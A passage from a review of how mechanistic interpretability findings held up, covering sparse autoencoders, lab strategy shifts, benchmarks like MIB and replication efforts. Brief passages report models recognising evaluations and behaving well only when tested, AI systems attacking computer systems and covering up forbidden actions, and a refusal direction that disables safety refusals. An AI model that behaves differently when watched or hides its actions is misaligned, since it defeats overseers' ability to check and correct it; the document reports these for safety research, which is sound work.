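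Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned another kind of network to output the board. It often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They cite a 2024 analysis that found many separate rules of thumb inside the original network rather than one compact algorithm. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and the two neighbouring squares are occupied. These results show limits on how the network can use its board representation in new tasks, but they do not contradict the finding that it uses one to predict moves.

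### Fifteen claims compared

The table below codes these two claims and thirteen others. It combines the two sparse-autoencoder episodes and adds GPT-4's neuron descriptions and the networks that combine permutations. The codes overlap with a list of pitfalls from Lan and colleagues, which includes missing sanity checks, missing causal validation and results shown only on favourable examples. The rules are:

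- Toy: the researchers trained the network on an artificial task, such as arithmetic or a game.
- Baseline: the original work lacked a simpler method or null model that later changed the conclusion.
- Single: nearly all the original evidence came from one model, task or dataset.
- Proxy: the main evidence was a correlation, a score or an impression, and no intervention tested the claim itself.
- Partial: the original work, or its usual reading, presented a correct account of part of the behaviour as complete or general.

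A question mark indicates a doubtful case.

| Claim | Toy | Baseline | Single | Proxy | Partial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | – | yes | – | yes | – | Overturned for some maps |
| Grammar probes | – | yes | – | yes | – | Reinterpreted |
| Concept neurons | – | – | – | ? | yes | Narrowed, disputed |
| Feature visualisation | – | yes | ? | yes | – | Narrowed |
| Attention as explanation | – | yes | – | yes | ? | Narrowed |
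| Induction heads | – | – | – | ? | yes | Narrowed |
| Causal tracing of facts | – | ? | ? | ? | – | Reinterpreted |
| Indirect-object circuit | – | – | yes | – | ? | Narrowed |
| Contrast-based probes | – | ? | – | yes | – | Explanation overturned |
| GPT-4's neuron descriptions | – | – | yes | yes | ? | Narrowed |
| Permutation networks | yes | – | – | – | yes | Narrowed |
| Sparse autoencoders | – | yes | – | yes | – | Narrowed, disputed |
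| Modular addition | yes | – | – | – | ? | Upheld for the network studied |
| Refusal direction | – | – | – | – | yes | Upheld, but not the only direction |
| Othello board | yes | – | yes | – | ? | Upheld, but linear |

Some question marks reflect mixed evidence. For example, the causal tests of induction heads mainly covered small models. The paper on contrast-based probes included principal component analysis, the simple method that later cast doubt on its explanation, but did not present it as evidence against that explanation.

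### How well each feature predicts revision

Reliance on proxy evidence best separates the revised claims from those that lasted. It clearly applies to seven of the twelve revised claims and possibly to three more, but to none of the three that lasted. The best counterexample is causal tracing, where researchers intervened on both activations and weights and still drew the wrong conclusion about where to edit facts. Those interventions did not directly test where the model stores a fact. In the refusal and Othello experiments, by contrast, researchers intervened on what each claim described and checked for the specific change in behaviour it predicted.

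Five of the revised claims clearly lacked a baseline, and two more possibly did. None of the claims that lasted lacked one; the Othello paper, for example, reported results for a random network from the start. This comparison is partly circular, because a missing baseline is easy to recognise only after someone has added it and got a different answer. A claim made without a baseline can also still be true. Early grammar probes lacked good controls, but later interventions confirmed that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words.

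Reliance on a single case is a weaker predictor of fragility. It clearly applies to two of the twelve revised claims and to one of the three lasting ones. The Othello result began with one game and one small architecture, and held when others extended it. The original paper on contrast-based probes used ten datasets and six models, but its claim was later revised. Repeating a test on more models cannot help if the test does not distinguish the claim from its alternatives. The 13 models in the refusal study were useful because each underwent a causal test.

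Claims about toy settings seem less fragile, since they make up two of the three lasting claims and only one of the revised ones. Small networks are easier to check thoroughly, and claims about them are narrower. The permutation networks are a counterexample, because two research groups gave incomplete accounts of a network with a single hidden layer. The risk increases when readers apply a toy result to other systems. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses Andrew Ng's conclusion from the Othello work that "LLMs build world models". The experiments support a narrower claim, that the Othello network learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves.

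Three revised claims were clearly partial accounts stated as general, and three more possibly were. The same is clearly true of the refusal direction and possibly true of both other lasting claims, so this feature does not separate revised claims from lasting ones. It is a better guide to the kind of revision, because every claim with a clear "yes" in this column kept a correct core and lost some of its scope.

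### Wording and method

The Othello paper made two claims based on the same network and data. Its claim that the network represents the board survived, but its claim that the representation is nonlinear did not. Similarly, the direction found in the refusal paper can control refusal, but other directions can too. In the Mary circuit, the finding that name movers copy names has held up better than the claim that 26 heads account for most of the behaviour.

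This pattern makes sense because one successful example can establish that a direction or representation exists, but showing that it is the only one, or that no linear version exists, requires searching all the alternatives. A failed search may mean only that researchers looked for the wrong thing. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because they tested for black and white. The claim did not hold up even though Li and colleagues had written only that the representation "appears" to be nonlinear.

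The wording of a claim is the better guide to which part of a finding will need revision, and the method is better for judging whether much of it will survive. The comparison slightly favours wording, because a weaker claim is by definition harder to refute. "The activations contain some information about grammar" was always likely to survive, but it is much less interesting than a claim about how the model uses grammar. A fairer test would have people rate the strength of each claim without knowing the outcomes.

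### How much weight the comparison can bear

Three lasting claims are very few. If the seven clear cases of proxy evidence were scattered at random among the fifteen claims, all three lasting ones would avoid them about 12% of the time:

$$\binom{8}{3} \Big/ \binom{15}{3} = \frac{56}{455} \approx 0.12$$

Counting the three doubtful cases as proxy evidence reduces this to about 2%, so the result depends heavily on a few judgements. Whoever assigns the codes also knows the outcomes, which makes it easy to find a flaw in a claim that failed and overlook the same flaw in one that held.

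The table also cannot show which feature mattered more, because the features occur together. Four of the five clear cases of a missing baseline date from before 2020, and all five relied on proxy evidence. The claims also received unequal scrutiny. Anyone with an open chat model can easily test the refusal direction, while outsiders cannot test the features that Anthropic found in its private Claude 3 Sonnet. Reclassifying even one claim would change the comparison considerably. If the modular addition claim counted as narrowed because other small transformers use different algorithms, only two lasting claims would remain.

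### Replication in psychology and economics

Other sciences have larger and less selective samples of retested findings. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported on attempts to repeat 100 published psychology studies. About 36% of the replications were statistically significant, compared with 97% of the originals. The strength of the original evidence was one of the best predictors of replication. Results with an original p-value below 0.001 replicated 63% of the time, and those with a p-value above 0.04 only 18% of the time. Surprising results replicated less often. In a 2016 project led by Colin Camerer, 11 of 18 economics experiments replicated, and those with stronger original evidence were again more likely to do so.

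Interpretability has no common measure of evidence like the p-value. The closest equivalent is the margin over a suitable control, which was large for the Othello probe. Psychology replications often failed to find the original effect, whereas in most of the interpretability episodes researchers could reproduce the original measurements but revised their interpretation. A strong p-value would not have protected the claims about contrast-based probes from revision, because the probes' accuracy was real but the explanation for it was wrong.

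## How quickly researchers changed their minds

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported its retests of psychology studies published seven years earlier. Interpretability researchers have often challenged one another's findings within a year or two. But a published challenge does not mean that anyone has changed their mind, so it helps to separate three intervals: from the claim to the first serious challenge, from that challenge to an acknowledgement by the original authors or a leading group, and from the acknowledgement to a change in what researchers do.

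| Finding | Claim | First serious challenge | Acknowledgement | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | December 2013 | October 2018 | – | Gradual |
| Attention as explanation | Mid-2010s | February 2019 | August 2019, in part | Gradual |
| Location of facts | February 2022 | January 2023 | – | Still incomplete in 2024 |
| Contrast-consistent search | December 2022 | 2023 | – | Modified method in 2024 |
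| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | Mid-2024 | Mid-2024 for the metrics, March 2025 for the method | March 2025 at Google DeepMind, during 2026 at Anthropic |

A dash means the step has no clear date. No single team started the practice of reading attention weights as reasons, so nobody could retract it. The August 2019 entry refers to Wiegreffe and Pinter, who defended attention but accepted the low correlations that Jain and Wallace had reported six months earlier.

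Changes in practice are also hard to date, because a method can stay in use for a purpose that the criticism does not affect. ROME, for example, has stayed in use for editing facts. But in 2024 some researchers were still using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, well over a year after Hase and colleagues had challenged that use.

The time between a claim and its first challenge shrank from nearly five years for saliency maps to about a year for the findings of 2022 and 2023. This is probably partly because checks became easier, since anyone can download an open model and repeat an experiment on it. But part of the trend is an artefact, because at most four years had passed since any 2023 claim by December 2026, so the table cannot include recent claims that will take longer to be challenged.

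Nick Cammarata took about six years to revise one older claim. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and their 2020 paper used it to introduce superposition. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata wrote that this was the only such circuit the two had shown, that nothing later in the network reads those neurons in combination, and that nobody seems to have published a second example. The explanation Cammarata now prefers had appeared in 2021, in what Cammarata calls a "forgotten subsection" of another paper Cammarata co-wrote.

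### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2025

The first studies of SAEs on language models appeared in September and October 2023. Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and OpenAI published its SAE for GPT-4 in June. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of that year on SAEs, hoping to make any activation readable.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and others on the team wrote that they had learned little in the first six months about whether that hope was justified. SAEs kept working on larger models, and new designs reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what lowering it would allow an SAE to do.

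Some researchers raised this problem at the time. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in July 2024, Bushnaq pointed out that inserting one of the best SAEs into a language model usually reduced it to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers reported the rise in loss on a linear scale, which hid this because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse on that scale than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Studying circuits of SAE features would also require inserting SAEs at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

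Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs, largely agreed with the criticism of the metrics and called the usual comparison with zeroed activations "really quite wonky". Nanda replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality" but guessed that SAEs could still be useful. Members of two leading groups thus accepted the criticism almost at once, although DeepMind did not lower the priority of SAE research until the following March. That delay was defensible because a method can be useful even if the metric used to judge it is bad, and nobody had yet compared SAEs with simpler methods on a wide range of tasks.

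Those comparisons came from AxBench in January 2025 and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues in February. In March, about 18 months after the first SAE papers, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind published their own negative results and announced the change of priority in the same post. The third interval was close to zero here because the people who ran the decisive experiments also decided what the team would work on.

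### Two essays from the spring of 2025

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more interpretability research and said he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Developers can currently find jailbreaks only by chance. Seeing inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Better explanations might also make new uses possible in finance and in safety-critical settings, where a few unexplained mistakes could be very harmful.

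Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite side in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They compared neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following individual molecules. They argued that because an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases in which safety problems tend to arise. They also reviewed past work, from saliency maps and feature visualisation to DeepMind's results on SAEs, and wrote that no finding had "stood the test of time".

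The essays disagree less directly than their dates suggest. Amodei mostly explained why interpretability would be valuable if it succeeded, which is not evidence that it will. Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly argued that it won't succeed. Their point about compression is persuasive against a complete account of a model, but weaker against an account of one behaviour. A single direction in a model's activations, for example, is a very short explanation of refusal, and researchers can use it to switch off most safety refusals in many models.

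That result also counts against their summary of the record, although they could reply that it supports the alternative they recommend, representation engineering. This approach, which Hendrycks had helped to develop, studies and edits patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits. The refusal direction is as much an example of representation engineering as of mechanistic interpretability.

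In the same months, Nanda was moving from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models completely to more modest aims, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that full understanding "hasn't really panned out" and that models are too messy for the robust guarantees some people want.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

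In its December 2025 post, DeepMind's team turned this view into a strategy. It would stop aiming at complete reverse engineering and work on problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. It would judge its work by practical tests called "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. These tasks would be chosen so that success was real evidence of progress. The team also admitted that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024. The main one was measuring SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity instead of by proxy tasks.

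In Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

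To justify its new approach, the DeepMind team cited not only failed experiments but also the rapid progress of AI, which had made new problems available for study, and the possibility that artificial general intelligence was only a few years away. It also advised researchers to look for neglected topics, and SAEs were no longer neglected. The team considered its strongest argument to be that the new approach seemed more useful, which could be true even if SAEs had performed better in every comparison.

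The team still regarded SAEs as a powerful way to discover things nobody had thought to look for, but did not think they were useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. It did not ask others to give up ambitious reverse engineering, and its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to keep.

One commenter objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their impact, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin writing one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related argument that interpretability methods take extra effort but have to compete with simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, so the research that survives is whatever scores best on the metric, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

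A team that changes its goal may drop a method that still suits the old one. DeepMind's decision is therefore good evidence that SAEs had disappointed as practical tools, but weaker evidence about whether they find the features a network uses.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic changed course later and more gradually. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that uses two language models in place of a dictionary. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

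Training rewards these descriptions for good reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the objective has much the same weakness as the SAE objective. But the researchers also checked their case studies with independent methods, and AI agents that used the descriptions beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the descriptions remain doubtful, because the first model can invent thoughts and nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it.

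SAEs were still in use 15 months after DeepMind lowered their priority. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new SAE variant from its fellowship programme, in a write-up that called SAEs "a valuable tool".

On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved over the past year from trying to explain networks completely to research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey first cited new needs for this research. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch less. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking".

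Lindsey also acknowledged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text was going well, though it was not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. So Anthropic's reasons overlapped with DeepMind's. But the 21 months between the two announcements don't show how long Anthropic took to accept the negative results on SAEs, because much of what changed its priorities happened after March 2025.

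### The response to good news

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable after all. The essay is a rough test of whether years of disappointments had made researchers reluctant to believe encouraging results.

Many readers readily accepted the essay's claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another the most important AI paper of the year. Cammarata responded that some people had taken the claims too far. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

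Prominent researchers Chris Potts, Neel Nanda and Jacob Hilton were much less enthusiastic and played the essay down. Hilton also complained that it gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Their caution may reflect past disappointments, but it was also reasonable because the 90% estimate was preliminary and Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis.

If neurons are already clean, much of the effort spent untangling them with SAEs was unnecessary. A researcher who rejects the essay might therefore be too pessimistic about networks or too attached to an earlier method. Cammarata had the opposite incentive in at least one respect, because writing the essay meant disowning some of the work that had made Cammarata's name.

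Researchers were quick to examine the claim. Anthropic published two studies of neurons in November, and inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on other models. By comparison, the first broad comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods had taken more than a year. Anthropic's studies came out so soon after the essay that the work had probably begun before it appeared, so they are not purely a response to it. Even so, there is little sign that researchers had become slower to investigate good news. The only change may be that leading figures had become slower to say publicly that they believed it.

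### Citations, surveys and forecasts

Because announcements show only what a few prominent people think, citations could help show how other researchers respond when a finding fails. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied this outside interpretability in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021), using papers from psychology, economics and general science journals that large replication projects had retested. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and the gap did not change after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of a failed paper acknowledged the failure.

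Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of interpretability. The closest is a count by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues of recent papers that cite INLP without mentioning either of its gentler alternatives. The count shows that the criticism had not reached everyone. But it leaves out papers that do mention an alternative, so it doesn't give the share of papers that omit them. Some of the papers counted may also cite INLP only as background.

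Measuring how quickly researchers changed their minds would require reading citations as well as counting them. A paper that cites Meng and colleagues might rely on causal tracing to locate facts, use ROME as an editing tool, or discuss the criticism by Hase and colleagues. Only the first would be a failure to update. Interpretability findings also tend to be reinterpreted rather than overturned, which makes it harder to decide what a citing author should acknowledge.

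Surveys provide even less evidence of how quickly researchers changed their minds. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people were working full-time on this kind of interpretability. It lists the essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott and DeepMind's December post among the critiques. The estimate suggests that the negative results did not drive everyone out of the field, but a single estimate cannot show whether the field was shrinking. To measure changes of mind, someone would have to ask the same researchers the same questions before and after a challenge.

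Forecasts would be better evidence than recollections. DeepMind's team predicted that SAE probes would generalise better, and lowered its opinion of SAEs when they did not. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI" by 2030 to 2035, but even then it would be difficult to judge whether one existed, because people could disagree about what counts.

### Fast correction or ignored warnings

Interpretability corrects itself quickly compared with psychology. Hase and colleagues challenged the main use of causal tracing within 11 months. DeepMind reversed its position on SAEs 18 months after the first papers, and published the failures of its own research programme in detail. A comment on the December 2025 post, evidently by Hendrycks, said that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for publishing the failures.

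The same comment called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems because of such doubts. He blamed the delay on the field's deference to a few admired researchers. Critics from explainable AI, the older field that produced saliency maps, say that mechanistic interpretability researchers distanced themselves from that field's work and then repeated its mistakes.

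In the acknowledgements of their post, DeepMind's researchers thank many people who had made the same points earlier, including Been Kim, a co-author of the 2018 study that tested saliency maps on randomised networks. More than six years passed before Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs on large language models, in January 2025.

Anthropic had run the test in 2023 on one-layer transformers, where the problem did not appear. Researchers relied too much on that result from a tiny network, which is an easier mistake to make than ignoring the test.

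Hendrycks's prediction also deserves less credit because it wasn't specific. Someone who doubted every interpretability finding in 2021 would have been right about SAE probes but wrong about the board in the Othello network. The earlier critics were most useful when they named a particular test that a finding might fail. Interpretability researchers then usually accepted the result quickly once someone had run the test, but were slow to run it on the next method.

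## Validation practices adopted in response

Researchers have tried to make validation tests routine so that nobody has to think of them again for each new method. Control tasks for probes were an early step, and causal scrubbing was a more ambitious one. Since 2023 researchers have added guidelines, shared benchmarks, statistical tests and organisations that check other people's papers. Some are in regular use, while others are still mostly proposals.

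### Guidelines for activation patching

Early activation patching studies corrupted prompts and measured the effects in different ways. In 2023, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared these choices in a paper on best practices, and two of their recommendations have influenced later work.

One practice is to corrupt a prompt by swapping words for similar ones instead of adding noise. Noise can push activations outside their normal range, and Lan and colleagues warn that a component may then look important when it isn't. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which a model should complete with a year after 1973. Changing 1973 to 1901 removes that constraint but leaves an ordinary sentence.

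Another practice is to measure the logit difference instead of the probability of the right answer. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only options and the logit for "Mary" is higher by 3, which gives it a probability of 95%. Ablating a negative name mover head raises the difference to 6. The logit difference has doubled, but the probability has risen by less than five percentage points, so a researcher who looks only at probabilities could easily miss the head.

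Both recommendations appear in *MIB*, a large benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), which also fixes the replacement prompt for every example. Fixing the prompt matters because the replacement partly defines the task. If a random name replaces "Mary", for instance, the test is whether the model ranks "Mary" above that name, rather than above "John". Despite the guidelines, some studies from 2026 still set activations to zero, which can be reasonable for a different question.

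### Networks with known mechanisms

A method for finding circuits is hard to check on an ordinary language model because nobody knows which circuits the model actually uses. Researchers used to compare the method's output with circuits that experts had found by hand, but those circuits could be wrong or incomplete.

Networks compiled with Tracr, a 2023 compiler, have become a common test case because the program each network implements is known in advance. Miller and colleagues used Tracr to compare ablations, and Shi and colleagues used two compiled networks to check their statistical tests.

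Compiled weights may look quite unlike weights that a network learns from data. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks, compromises by training each network to implement a circuit chosen in advance. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for the Mary task and used it in their benchmark. Because they knew its circuit, they could measure directly how often a method ranks an edge in that circuit above one outside it.

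### Shared benchmarks

Researchers usually choose how to test their own methods, so it is hard to tell whether one method improves on another. RAVEL, from 2024, tests whether a method can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it. SAEBench, from 2025, collects tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that go beyond reconstruction and sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues used tests of this kind to compare SAEs with frozen versions, and showed that a good score can require surprisingly little learning.

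MIB compares different kinds of method on the same four tasks. Interpretability researchers had extensively studied two of them, the Mary task and arithmetic. The other two use multiple-choice questions, which researchers had mostly neglected. MIB uses GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to eight billion parameters.

The first part of MIB scores methods for finding circuits. Let $m$ be the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C_k$ the circuit a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. Faithfulness is

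$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A single circuit's score depends heavily on its size, so Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combine the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR is higher when the circuits perform the task well, and CMD is lower when they behave like the full model. A method that leaves out the negative name movers might find circuits with $f = 1.2$ at every size, giving a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. Another method whose circuits all have $f = 0.9$ would do worse on CPR (0.9) but better on CMD (0.1). Earlier studies often used "faithfulness" for both goals.

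The table shows some of the results for the Mary task. The first column of scores is for the network with a known circuit, and higher is better. The other columns show CMD, for which lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
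| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The two EAP-IG methods improve on EAP's gradient estimates by averaging over several steps between the original and replacement prompts. EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across tasks, models and both scores. Information flow routes involve no intervention and include an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. They generally did worse than the EAP methods.

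Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they ran it on fewer examples, since the method is slow. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing at once.

Success on the known circuit did not reliably predict success on ordinary models. Information flow routes tied with EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit but were barely better than random on Qwen. The comparison isn't perfect, because AUROC, used on the known circuit, measures which edges a method finds, while CMD, used on Qwen, measures what the resulting circuit does. Still, testing only on the known circuit would have given no reason to prefer either method.

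The second part of MIB tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If a method has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activation from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall. In Llama-3.1 8B, DAS passed this test 65% of the time at its best layer, compared with 58% for selected neurons and 55% for selected SAE features. For the same variable in Gemma-2 2B, DAS reached only 35%, compared with 43% for neurons and 44% for SAE features. Across the benchmark, SAE features were no better than neurons, which supports the earlier negative results on SAEs.

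A high benchmark score can also be misleading. MIB allows non-linear methods in this part, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough non-linear map can match an algorithm even to a network with random weights. MIB's private test set offers some protection. For the Mary task, it contains names absent from the public data, and the map that Sutter and colleagues trained failed on unfamiliar names, so it would probably do badly on this set. A map that generalised better could still score well without showing that the model uses the algorithm.

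A method that leads a benchmark can still do badly elsewhere, as one from the EAP family did on Makou and colleagues' copying task.

### Statistical tests of circuits

A circuit's faithfulness score of 87% means little unless we know what other circuits would score. Shi and colleagues developed a set of tests to address this problem and applied them to six circuits from earlier work.

Their sufficiency test compares a circuit with random ones. They build 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit reaches a chosen size. They then count how often the proposed circuit matches the full model more closely than a random one does. The null hypothesis is that it would win less than 90% of such comparisons. If its true rate were exactly 90%, the number of wins $W$ would follow a binomial distribution:

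$$P(W \ge w) = \sum_{i=w}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.9^{\,i}\, 0.1^{\,100-i}$$

This gives a probability of about 0.058 for at least 95 wins and about 0.024 for at least 96. At the usual 5% threshold, a circuit therefore needs at least 96 wins to pass.

The Mary circuit and a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing a range of years both passed the comparison with random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit that large can still lack an essential edge, and these results are good evidence that the published circuits were not arbitrary selections.

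Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Both networks compiled with Tracr passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests work as intended. A circuit for induction in a small transformer passed independence and minimality. The Mary circuit and the circuit for years passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary circuit and 50% from the circuit for years without much effect on faithfulness.

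The equivalence test counts how often a circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored only slightly lower on every prompt would fail. A circuit passes the equivalence test if researchers find no significant difference, and the independence test if they find no significant dependence, so it may pass only because the dataset is too small to reveal one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

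The choice of ablation affects these tests too. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from similar prompts, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the Mary circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros.

Software for running the tests has been released. MIB and Mahale's preregistered grid also use random circuits as a control, so at least this part of the approach is in use.

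### Practical tasks and simple baselines

After its disappointment with SAEs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team began advising researchers to judge methods on practical tasks and compare them with simple baselines. Other groups also work this way, for example in AuditBench and Anthropic's tests of neurons.

Success on a practical task supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. For example, ROME can edit facts successfully even though causal tracing doesn't show which layer to edit. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers also need causal assumptions to predict when success on a practical test will carry over to new conditions. Lan and colleagues similarly argue that the claim that a steering method "works" depends on a benchmark, which may leave out the cases that matter after deployment.

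### Replication groups

Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, ran a replication fellowship in 2026. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, written by the group's founder, describes its approach. The group rebuilds each experiment from the paper's description, because rerunning the original code would reproduce its bugs. It then checks the statistics and baselines, and whether the effect is specific to one model.

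The group's founder expected most papers to hold up with at most two very minor problems, and said that people asked to find bad papers will find them, just as people asked to find haunted houses will. When choosing papers to replicate, the group considers each paper's influence, how much other research depends on it, how likely it seems to fail, the cost of replication and how recent it is, so any failure rate the group reports will not be an estimate for the whole field.

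Some readers doubted that such a group was necessary, because AI companies may already replicate important results privately and influential findings attract critics anyway. The founder replied that outsiders do not benefit from private checks, and that by the time a finding is influential, others have already built on it. The history of SAEs supports the second point.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. The models' activations resembled the word's concept more closely when he told them to think about it. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, one of the fellowship's projects, found the same effect in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters.

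The replication used a stricter baseline. Lindsey had compared the similarity with zero, while the fellows compared it with the similarities that unrelated concepts produce. The fellows also had to correct for massive activations in the Gemma models, which otherwise made the results very noisy.

The original finding held up and extends to more models, but it may be less remarkable than it first seemed. The effect appeared even in the smallest models and showed no clear trend with size, so the fellows doubt that it involves a model monitoring its own thoughts. They favour a simpler explanation that Lindsey had already suggested, in which the instruction marks certain tokens as worth attending to. They did not test this mechanism directly.

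Researchers also continue to check one another's work informally. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* divides a 2026 paper into four claims: that models keep some intermediate results in a kind of "cognitive space", that a new tool finds this space better than an older one, that the tool is useful in practice, and that the space is analogous to a "global workspace", an idea from theories of consciousness. The review reports that the core claims replicated on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Separating the claims is useful because replicating the first would not settle whether the space is analogous to a global workspace.

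### Continuous review

Peer reviewers usually judge a paper once, but much of the evidence about it arrives later. Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. Users would debate proposed guidelines and link to experiments that support or contradict them. The site would also record which claims depend on which assumptions, and alert followers of a claim if one of its assumptions proved false.

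Such a system could have helped with SAEs, where many studies relied on the same few metrics. But it needs contributors, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet. They hope public records of reviews and partial results will count towards researchers' careers, as contributions to open-source software sometimes do.

They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Mahale's grid shows how two teams could satisfy every item and still disagree about where the Mary circuit is.

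### Automated checking of papers

AI agents can do some of the work that reviewers rarely have time for, such as running a paper's code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system for evaluating interpretability research. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, tries to reproduce the experiments, and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data.

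One evaluation covered 30 research projects, ten written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, most often code that did not run properly. About 80% had at least one coherence problem, and the most common fault in the consistency checks was missing statistical significance.

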